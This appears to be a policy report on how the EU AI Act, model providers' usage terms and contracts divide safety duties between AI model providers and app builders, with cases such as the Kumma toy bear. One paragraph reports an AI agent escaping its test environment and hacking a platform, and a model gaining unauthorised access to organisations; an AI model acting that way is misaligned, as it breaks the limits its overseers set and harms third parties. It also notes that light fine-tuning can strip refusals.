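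Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the Act doesn't state who may see these logs or when one firm must give them to another. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, with support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. Article 12 also describes the purposes of the logs but doesn't expressly require them to identify the model version, so a builder could perhaps comply and still be unable to tell which version gave a harmful answer.

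Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The builder of a high-risk system must report such an incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. The builder must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

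Those duties depend on traceability, because a builder with poor logs will find it harder to show that its system probably caused the harm. The builder may also need the model provider's help, but Meyers and colleagues find no specific duty for the other firms in the chain to cooperate in the investigation.

They also identify a gap in who must warn whom. Some duties depend on whether the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models and based largely on the computing power used to train them.

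| Firm that learns of a serious incident | Must it tell the authorities? | Must it tell other firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Yes | Yes, the app builder first |
| Builder of a high-risk system | Yes | No duty to tell the model provider |
| Builder of another AI system | If it has reason to believe the app presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | No duty to tell the model provider |
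| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Yes | No duty to tell app builders |
| Provider of another general-purpose model | No | No duty to tell app builders |

Suppose two companies build medical scribes on the same model. One discovers that the model sometimes records a negative test result as positive, and reports the resulting injury to its national authority. The Act's incident rules don't require the first company to tell the model provider. If the provider hears of the problem anyway, those rules don't require it to tell the second company, which keeps using the model.

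Meyers and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have wanted to limit the burden on model providers and leave reporting to firms that can better judge whether the model or the app was at fault. That concern is reasonable when a provider has many thousands of customers, because most of their complaints will have nothing to do with the model. It is less persuasive for serious incidents, which should be much rarer. Contracts can also require firms to share information, though a small app builder can seldom negotiate such a term.

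The more damaging gap is probably that builders have no duty to tell the model provider about injuries. A provider often can't see what happens after its model replies, so it may depend on builders to learn of an injury. Once it knows, it can fix the model for everyone or warn its other customers. The builder that reported the injury can do neither, for the same reason that Nestlé couldn't directly warn everyone who had bought the oil.

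Meyers and colleagues propose a shared system for reporting incidents across industries, with standard forms and protections for trade secrets and security. The food industry already has a similar system. When Danone recalled its formula, FSAI used the EU's rapid alert system to notify every affected country. An AI alert would need to give the exact model version, because a builder couldn't tell from "GPT" or "Claude" alone whether its app was affected.

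## What do model providers demand of app builders, and do they enforce it?

Contracts can fill some of the gaps that the law leaves. Every builder that rents a model accepts the provider's access terms, usually a usage policy on what the builder may do with the model and a business agreement on payment, suspension and liability. These terms cover any app built on the model, including apps that no AI law singles out.

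### What the terms require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* ban many of the same things, including help with weapons, hacking, fraud, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Google lists banned uses in a separate policy, and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) add some rules for developers. The companies differ more over products for children and patients.

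| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps for children | Allowed, but must not expose minors to sexual, violent or graphic self-harm content | Allowed with extra safeguards, such as age checks and filters | Banned if aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them |
| Medical advice | Tailored advice needs a licensed professional's involvement | A qualified person must review personal advice before the patient gets it | Banned, along with clinical use |
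| Legal advice | Same as medical | Same as medical | Warning not to rely on the model for it |
| Telling users they are talking to an AI | No general rule | Required for consumer chatbots | No rule in these terms |
| Identity | Accurate account details | Builder must help verify its identity and use on request | Developer must be 18 or over |
| Watching for abuse | Automated classifiers | Automated detection, and periodic audits of children's products | Logs of prompts and responses, kept for a limited time |

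Google's age rule would bar the hypothetical homework tutors from the Gemini API, since most of their users are probably under 18. Companies that use Gemini through Google's cloud platform have a separate contract. A ban is easy to understand but gives no guidance to a builder that ignores it.

Anthropic instead sets conditions for medical advice. The person who reviews it must have the training to judge it and the authority to change it, and the patient must be told that AI helped produce it. The rule doesn't cover internal summaries, so it probably wouldn't apply to a tool like Epic's, which condenses a patient's notes for a doctor. General information about nutrition or sleep is also exempt, so a tutoring app could explain what a healthy diet is without a dietitian reading every answer.

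By contrast, provider rules would cover the dangerous fast that the homework tutor recommended in the earlier example. OpenAI forbids builders to use its models to promote unhealthy dieting to minors, and Anthropic forbids promoting or facilitating eating disorders. The tutor's builder could lose its access over this answer even though the provider's model wrote it and the builder never wanted it. Losing access would be harsh if the model is at fault, but the builder chose to offer the model to 14-year-olds and could have tested it on questions about weight.

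OpenAI's rules on disclosure are looser than Anthropic's. An app that pretended to be a person would probably break OpenAI's ban on deceit and impersonation, but an app that didn't say it was an AI might not. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do require disclosure for one feature, which creates synthetic voices from a written description.

### What the provider keeps doing itself

All three companies leave the builder to decide whether the model is safe enough for a particular product. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the builder responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit the builder's purpose and whether a person should review them. The builder must also warn users that factual statements may be wrong. Google lets the builder choose the safety settings, though it may review apps that loosen them. For children's products, Anthropic lists age verification, content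 filters, monitoring and educational material as measures to consider, reasoning that the builder best understands how its users behave.

The providers themselves run the safeguards that work across all their customers. Anthropic runs filters that can block a response as the model produces it, and Google's service includes features that block harmful content. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all look for signs of abuse and can cut a customer off. OpenAI and Anthropic also let builders attach a coded user identifier to requests, so the provider can spot one abusive user among thousands without learning who it is.

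This division roughly matches what each firm can do best, but the builder's duties are more binding. The builder promises to take its precautions and can lose access to the model if it doesn't, while the provider mostly describes its own safeguards without promising that they will work. For example, Anthropic "may provide" child-safety instructions for builders to add to their apps, and warns that such measures are not infallible.

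Such a general warning is also less useful than the one a food supplier must give. A company that sells untreated peanuts has to tell its customer which hazards it has not controlled. In their terms, the providers warn that the model can be wrong, but they don't tell a toy maker, for example, whether anyone has tested it in hour-long conversations with a five-year-old.

### Who pays under the contract

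Anthropic supplies its models "as is", with no warranty that their answers are accurate. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would broadly match their documentation and disclaimed almost everything else. A flour mill couldn't use a clause like this to avoid its duty to supply safe flour, because food law imposes that duty regardless of the contract.

Both companies also limit what a builder can recover from them to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), an automated record of those terms, shows OpenAI's cap still in place in the version dated 1 January 2026.

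App A, the tutor that spends $4.00 per subscriber per month on its model, would pay the provider $480,000 a year if it had 10,000 subscribers. If a court ordered App A to pay an injured student $3 million, it could normally recover at most $480,000 from the provider, and perhaps nothing, because both contracts also exclude indirect losses.

The student might sue the provider instead. The builder may then have to cover the provider's costs under an indemnity, which is a promise to pay when someone else makes a claim. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required builders to cover any third-party claim related to their apps. Anthropic's narrower indemnity covers claims about data the builder or its users submit and about uses that break Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that Anthropic's own misconduct or breach caused the claim.

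The 12-month cap doesn't apply to these indemnities, so OpenAI could in principle ask App A for the full $3 million. App A earns $120,000 a year and would go bankrupt long before it paid. For a thin app, the indemnity therefore probably adds little to the incentive to be careful, and it gives the provider little real protection. (Courts may also refuse to honour some of these clauses.)

Both providers give indemnities of their own, but only for claims that their services infringe copyright or other intellectual property. OpenAI withdraws this protection if a builder disabled or did not use its relevant filters or safety features. Neither company offers similar terms for injury claims. If a provider agreed to cover part of the damages for builders that used its child-safety filters, even a builder with small profit margins would have a reason to turn them on.

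### The Kumma teddy bear

The best-documented case of a provider enforcing its terms involves FoloToy, a Singapore-based company that sold a plush bear called Kumma. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o to talk with children.

Companies sell AI toys for children aged 3 to 12. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other such toys and had its researchers talk to them. The researchers checked for sexual content, advice on finding dangerous objects and attempts to keep a child from leaving, and they examined parental controls and privacy. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the toys' safeguards varied and sometimes broke down entirely.

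Kumma did worst. According to Combs (2025), it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes. Landymore adds in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that it told the researchers where to find pills and talked about sexual roleplay between teachers and students.

The researchers were adults looking for problems, so the test can't show how often a child would hear such things. But one toy talked about sex at length and introduced ideas the researchers had not raised, which makes it harder to attribute its responses to their questions.

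OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit of them all, according to Futurism.

Kumma was back on sale by December. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The suspension probably helped bring about this improvement in about a month, but the bad publicity and FoloToy's loss of sales just before Christmas may have helped too.

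It is less clear whether the suspension kept FoloToy away from OpenAI's models. In 2026 the company was still advertising access to GPT-5.1, but when PIRG asked, OpenAI said FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy could be advertising access it doesn't have, using a new account opened under another name, or running one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the last case the advertising would still be wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model.

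FoloToy might also have bought access through a company that resells several providers' models. OpenAI's new policy would make this harder, because it requires any service that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models to get OpenAI's approval. OpenAI has not disclosed the terms of the suspension, so parents can't tell what FoloToy would have to do to regain access, or which model their child's bear is using.

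### Other toys in 2026

The scandal did not deter other companies. Sharp started selling a talking toy in Japan in April 2026, and Huawei's plush toy sold 10,000 units in China in its first week, according to *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys* (2026). More than 1,500 AI toy companies had registered in China by October 2025. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter urging the US Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive marketing of these toys. A search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results, priced from under $10 to $999.

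FoloToy was evidently not the only company that needed watching. Common Sense Media tested AI toys in January and found that 27% of responses were not appropriate for children, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). That figure depends heavily on which questions the testers chose, and Common Sense Media, like PIRG, campaigns on children's safety.

In March, PIRG found more than two dozen toys whose sellers claimed the toys used leading AI models, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Sellers of at least five claimed the toys ran on Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors.

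Some of these sellers may be lying about which model they use, since a famous model's name helps sell a toy. But PIRG found them by reading advertisements, and Google could do the same. Google should also find it much easier than a parent or a consumer group would to check whether a toy that advertises Gemini really uses it.

PIRG also tried signing up as a developer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI requested only basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number, and asked nothing substantive about its plans. Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use the models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

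Asking customers on a form whether they make products for children is a weak check, because a careless toy maker can give a false answer. But the provider learns which honest customers do, and can send them guidance, apply stricter filters to their traffic and audit them first. Without that information, a provider may struggle to tell when a request is unsafe to answer, because many questions about matches are harmless when an adult asks them, and the text may not show that the person asking is five years old.

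PIRG complains that AI companies don't offer their own chatbots to young children but let almost anyone with a credit card use their models to do so. OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT but lets several toy makers use its models. It told PIRG that its rules against endangering minors apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to help enforce them. Its position is defensible if toy makers add the protections that ChatGPT lacks, but OpenAI doesn't check whether they do before giving them access.

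### OpenAI's abandoned app reviews

OpenAI used to do more checking before apps launched. The change log in its usage policies shows that in early 2022 it had a process called App Review. In October it stopped requiring developers to get approval before launching. On 9 November it dropped the requirement to register apps and announced that it would look for violations using automated and manual methods.

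Three weeks after that, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the number of people building on its models soared. Reviewing every app by hand would now be very expensive, and most apps pose little danger. But registration alone is cheap, and a provider could review only a few categories, such as toys and companion apps for teenagers. OpenAI similarly already requires customers in national security and law enforcement to get its approval first.

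### What providers do not publish

Nobody outside the model providers can measure how well they enforce their terms. OpenAI publishes reports on selected accounts it has banned for fraud, hacking or propaganda, and Anthropic publishes totals of banned accounts. These disclosures don't show how many app builders either company has suspended, why, or how long the harmful apps had been running.

Anthropic tells builders of children's products that it will audit them periodically, but its guidelines don't give the number of audits or their results. The procedure for handling violations is fairly forgiving. If a builder has a high rate of violations and hasn't adopted the recommended safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them, and may suspend it if it refuses or the violations continue. No provider has published a list of the children's products that use its models.

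Independent tests give a rough idea of what enforcement misses. OpenAI reviews apps for its GPT Store, yet most of the apps that Rodriguez and colleagues tested there broke OpenAI's policies at least once. OpenAI has less control over apps that builders sell elsewhere, so their compliance may well be worse, though the researchers didn't test this.

OpenAI's current policy could make such tests harder to carry out because it bans "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI has a reason for the ban, since a researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack looks much like an attacker. But PIRG's unsolicited tests of Kumma led to FoloToy's suspension. An exception for people who test finished consumer products and report what they find would have little downside for OpenAI.

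### Why enforcement is difficult

A builder that loses one provider can move to another. The large providers offer broadly similar interfaces, so changing the model behind an app that adds little to it may take a programmer a day or less. The threat of suspension works best on a builder that depends on a particular model or has promised its customers that model by name. Providers could share the names of builders they have suspended for endangering children. But competitors that agree to refuse the same customers may face antitrust problems, and a wrongly accused builder would lose every supplier at once.

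Open-weight models make switching even easier. On paper, Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 resembles the other companies' terms. It bans illegal uses and the unlicensed practice of law or medicine, forbids passing off the model's output as human work, and requires builders to tell users about known dangers. Meta also supplies the model without warranties and requires the builder to indemnify it against third-party claims. If a builder breaks these rules, Meta can end the licence, and the builder must then delete the model.

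Meta can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies of its models, so it would have to learn of a licence breach from someone else and then sue, perhaps in a country where it has little chance of winning. The licence may influence a large company that worries about lawsuits, but it would do little to stop a $10-toy seller that changes its name every few months. A provider that rents out access to its model has far more power over builders, but only while they keep renting.

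The provider also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it polices. App A's $480,000 a year would be trivial to OpenAI, which stands to lose much more from headlines about a dangerous children's app. The conflict is more serious with customers that spend hundreds of millions. OpenAI can also grant chosen partners exceptions to some of its rules. It considers their safeguards when it does so, but the public cannot check whether a large contract gets a partner more lenient treatment. FoloToy was a small customer whose failure was very public, so its case is weak evidence of how a provider would treat a large customer whose problem had drawn little attention.

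Privacy also limits monitoring. Under the 2025 rules described in Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google may log suspicious prompts sent to its models on its cloud platform and have staff assess them. But customers with an invoiced billing account are exempt from this logging, and others can ask to opt out. Invoiced customers tend to be larger businesses, which Google probably knows better and which often have strict confidentiality duties. Still, the exemption leaves Google with less evidence about some of the apps that may reach the most people.

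This conflict is particularly serious for children's products. A provider that kept every conversation between a child and a toy could find dangerous answers more easily, but it would also be storing children's secrets. Murray and colleagues warn that criminals can use recordings of a child's voice to imitate the child and trick the parents. A provider could reduce the risk by scanning conversations automatically and keeping only the ones its filters flag, but it would then miss any dangerous answers the filters didn't catch.

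### The case for relying on contracts

Providers can reasonably argue that contracts work much faster than laws. OpenAI cut FoloToy off within days, without a court or a new statute, and the bear was safer within about a month. The US food traceability rule is still unenforced four years after the FDA published it. Contracts also apply across borders, as supermarkets' standards for their suppliers do. When an American consumer group found the problems with Kumma, OpenAI could act against FoloToy, a Singapore company, without an American regulator that had power over it.

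Contracts can also fit each use more closely than a general law. Anthropic's rules distinguish between an app that explains how a drug works and one that tells a patient to change the dose, and they require an emergency stop when a model controls dangerous machinery. The company can revise these rules as it learns. It once did not allow its models in products for minors, but it changed this because tutoring and test preparation could benefit younger users, according to its *Updating our Usage Policy*.

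The same flexibility lets a provider weaken its rules whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the company's extra requirements for high-risk uses to products that consumers use directly. Anthropic has since extended them to anyone who uses its models for high-risk advice or decisions, including employers that screen job applicants. The change protects more people, but only Anthropic's own judgment and its customers' reactions kept it from weakening the requirements instead.

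Builders also find it hard to plan around terms that change often. Anthropic can normally change its business terms with 30 days' notice. A company building a tutoring app might spend months adding the safeguards one provider requires, then find that the rules have changed or that it must switch to a provider with different rules.

The biggest weakness of contracts is that only the provider can enforce them. The terms allow it to suspend a builder but don't require it to. A parent who discovers that a toy breaks OpenAI's policy can report it, but can't make OpenAI act or find out what it decided. In the Kumma case, a consumer group tested the toy and journalists applied pressure, but most thin apps will never get that much attention.

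## What does the EU AI Act require of each firm?

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates models and products separately. One set of duties applies to firms that train general-purpose models and supply them in the EU. Firms that turn those models into products have other duties, which depend mainly on what the product is for. For example, the builder of a homework tutor has few duties, while the builder of a tool that ranks job applicants will have many from December 2027.

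### Documents for app builders

Article 53(1)(b) requires a model provider to give app builders enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documents must cover

- the model's intended tasks and the provider's acceptable-use policy;
- its architecture, and the formats it accepts and produces;
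- what a builder needs in order to integrate it, including instructions;
- the type and origin of the data behind it, and how the provider selected them.

The provider must keep these documents up to date and supply them without waiting for a request. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes the result as an information pipeline that depends heavily on the quality of the documents.

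The list gives more detail on how to connect a model than on what might go wrong with it. The builder of a homework tutor could receive every item and still not know whether anyone had tested how the model responds to a 14-year-old who wants to lose weight. The general duty to explain limitations might cover this, but it is much less specific than the list.

Model providers must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare this documentation or the documentation for builders, as long as the model's parameters, architecture and usage information are public. A builder that downloads such a model may have to test it to find its limitations.

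### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The same rules apply to open-source models.

Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

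An app builder could not deal with most of these hazards, so it makes sense to assign responsibility for them to the provider. But they are large-scale harms. Bad diet advice to one teenager isn't obviously a systemic risk, and Article 55 doesn't clearly require the provider to look for it.

### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, but signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

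For app builders, the most useful part of the Code is a standard form for documenting a model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) quotes a commitment to update this documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model. Signatories also promise to publish contact details for builders and to answer necessary requests for further information, normally within 14 days. But a builder has to know what to ask, and the Code doesn't require a provider to run a new test at a builder's request.

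### What the Commission has enforced since August 2026

Model providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office can now demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

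The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, but it quickly moved to formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August and reports that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. More than thirty model providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Firms that only build on those providers' models did not receive them.

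In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more. Legal experts disagree on whether the Act covers the incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's warning that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

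Requests and warnings are a modest start, and the AI Office may struggle to do much more soon. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

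National authorities, not the AI Office, supervise most thin apps. The AI Office supervises an app only if the same company also makes the model, or if the app is part of a very large online platform or search engine. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a homework tutor that another company builds on the same model. National authorities were slow to get ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

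The AI Office has also opened a channel for app builders to report model providers that break the rules. This gives builders a check on providers, which police builders through their access terms. A builder that depends on one provider may hesitate to report that provider, although the AI Office promises confidentiality.

### When an app builder becomes a model provider

A firm that modifies a model, such as by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This test comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't legally binding. The Commission decides case by case, but generally presumes a change is significant if the modification used more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original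 model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Suppose a provider trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold would be a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

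A tutoring company then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. By the same rule, this takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the original training compute. The company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

A builder often can't find out how much computing power the original training took, in which case it can use a fixed threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. For the model in the example, the fixed threshold would be about 63 times lower than the one based on the actual training figure, so a builder can become a provider with less computing power if the original provider doesn't disclose that figure. The tutoring company would still be far below the fixed threshold.

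A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. It is unclear whether several small modifications count together, and Orrick advises firms to track them in case they do.

A firm can also become a model provider without doing any training, if it builds a model into a product for the EU market and the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU. A small builder could therefore have to give the authorities documents about training that it had no part in and knows nothing about.

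### Cheap changes can remove safeguards

Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. A company can use a lot of computing power to teach a model Finnish without making it less safe. But a short round of fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as in the experiments that Goh and colleagues cited. Fine-tuning on the tutoring company's 20,000 conversations could do the same with less than a millionth of the computing power used to train the original model.

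In principle, the guidelines can deal with this, because computing power is only an indicator. If someone removed the refusals that stop a powerful model from helping with biological weapons, the European Commission could argue that the model's systemic risk had changed significantly. But the Commission's FAQ describes the threshold more rigidly, as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. A firm that reads the FAQ could reasonably conclude that a modification that uses little computing power is outside the AI Office's remit.

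When a modification falls below the threshold, it isn't clear who must keep the model's documentation accurate. Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider stays responsible, except perhaps when the modifier markets the model under its own name. The Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider about its changes. The provider can require this by contract, along with audits and compensation for fines. A provider of an open-weight model could lose its open-source exemption by imposing strict terms, though the Commission allows reasonable restrictions on dangerous uses.

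The threshold has a good practical justification. Without one, thousands of small companies would have to write copyright policies and training summaries because they had fine-tuned a model on their own customer-service emails, which would make nobody safer. A lower threshold would bring in more of these companies and still miss the ways of removing safeguards that use the least compute, so the problem is more with using compute as the measure than with where the threshold is set. A law could instead regulate dangerous modifications directly, regardless of how much compute they use.

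### Who becomes responsible for a high-risk app?

For high-risk AI systems, the Act's main rules on how firms share duties are in Article 25. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows the new text. A firm takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
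- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third route matters most for thin apps because it requires no technical change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system, adds a prompt template and uses it to rank job applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

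The second route may apply to model updates. A substantial modification is a change that was not planned for in the original safety assessment and that alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance. According to Schnurr, replacing the model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version could qualify, depending on which changes the assessment planned for. If it does, the tool needs a new assessment. A builder whose provider changes models every few months should therefore plan for updates in its first assessment.

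An update to one product can also cause problems in others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a surgical risk score to set the sensitivity of a separate alarm on the ward. An update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm may now work less well because its maker tested it with the old scores. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, so the Act may not require a new assessment of either.

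### What the earlier firm must hand over

When a new firm becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, the original provider loses that role but must help the new one. The original Act described this help only in general terms. The Omnibus added three specific items: technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing and validation. The information about limitations and failure modes is the closest thing in the Act to the warning that a peanut supplier must give.

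The original provider doesn't owe any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies a system, model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must specify the information, access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which would help builders without their own lawyers.

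An app builder may therefore have three different claims to information.

| | Article 53(1)(b) | Article 25(2) | Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must help | Model provider | Provider of the original AI system | Supplier of any model, system, tool or service in the product |
| Who gets the help | Any builder that integrates the model | The firm that became the high-risk provider | Provider of the high-risk system |
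| What they get | Standard documentation | Documentation, known failures and access for testing | Whatever they need to comply, as set out in a written agreement |
| Exemption | Free and open-source models without systemic risk | A clear ban on high-risk use | Free and open-source suppliers, except of general-purpose models |

An app company that pays for access to a model alone, as most do, cannot rely on Article 25(2), because it covers only AI systems. The company needs the written agreement under Article 25(4) instead.

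### The new dates

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes employment and education among the uses with the December 2027 date. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

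The EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25. A company building an applicant-ranking tool today therefore can't yet use Article 25 to demand the list of known failures, though it can already get the standard documentation under Article 53.

If a system is on the market before the deadline, the company can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This grace period is meant to spare firms from redoing finished products, but it gives them a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

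The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promised guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026. In May, the Commission was still seeking views on their content, according to HumanXAI (2026), and in June Schnurr described them as forthcoming. Builders were already asking their suppliers what help they would get.

### One app, sold twice

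Suppose a small company adds an interface to a rented model and sells it to offices under its own name, as a general chatbot called Clerk. Clerk isn't high-risk under the Act. Since August 2026, the company has had to make sure users know they are talking to an AI and mark generated content so that software can detect it. It must also avoid the practices the Act bans, such as harmfully exploiting vulnerable people. But the Act doesn't require the company to test Clerk's answers before selling it.

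Likewise, the builder of the homework tutor that recommended a dangerous fast has no specific duty under the Act to test for such advice, and the model provider has no clear duty to do so. Other EU laws may help, but the AI Act largely leaves this hazard to contracts and to liability after harm occurs.

The Omnibus adds one safety duty for ordinary apps. From 2 December 2026, nobody may offer an AI system that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable safeguards against this. The Omnibus's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, which only firms able to change the model can do, and filtering its output, which app builders can also do. The builder of a thin image app would have to combine the provider's safeguards with its own, but would be responsible for the finished product.

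In January 2028, the company relaunches Clerk as a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. It changes only the instructions to the model and the sales page. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so the company must now manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight and show that the tool is accurate and secure. It must also assess the tool's compliance before selling it and register it in an EU database. The exception for systems that only do preparatory work doesn't apply, because Clerk profiles people.

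| | Clerk as a general chatbot | Clerk as an applicant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | No | Yes |
| Company's main duties | Disclose that it is AI, mark generated content | The same, plus the full set of high-risk duties |
| Help from the model provider | Standard documentation | The same, plus help under a written agreement |
| Supervisor | National authority | National authority |

The company can do some of this work alone. It can send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings, much as Rickman did with care records. Finding out why the rankings differ is harder, because the company may need to know what data the provider used, whether the provider corrected for bias and how performance varies between groups. It may also need logs that only the provider or a cloud host holds.

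If the company had relaunched Clerk in November 2027, it could have kept selling the tool under the grace period until it significantly changed the design.

The result also changes if a customer turns Clerk into a high-risk system. Say a recruitment agency buys the general version and sets it up to rank applicants. The agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and Clerk's maker must give it documents, details of known failures and access for testing, unless Clerk's terms clearly rule out high-risk use. The agency might not realise this, since it may think of itself as a customer that only wrote a prompt.

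Less deliberate uses are harder to classify. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Staff in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, but still rank the candidates by hand. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider of high-risk AI. If it does, a great many employers would become providers, but if it does not, a company could avoid the rules by letting its staff write the prompts.

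### Should information go directly or along the chain?

A written agreement is harder to arrange when a builder doesn't know all its suppliers. Schnurr (2026) discusses this problem in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a companion paper for the think tank CERRE. For example, a recruitment tool may run on one company's assistant, which contains models from several others. The tool's builder may have no contract with the model providers or know who they are, and the providers may not know that the tool exists.

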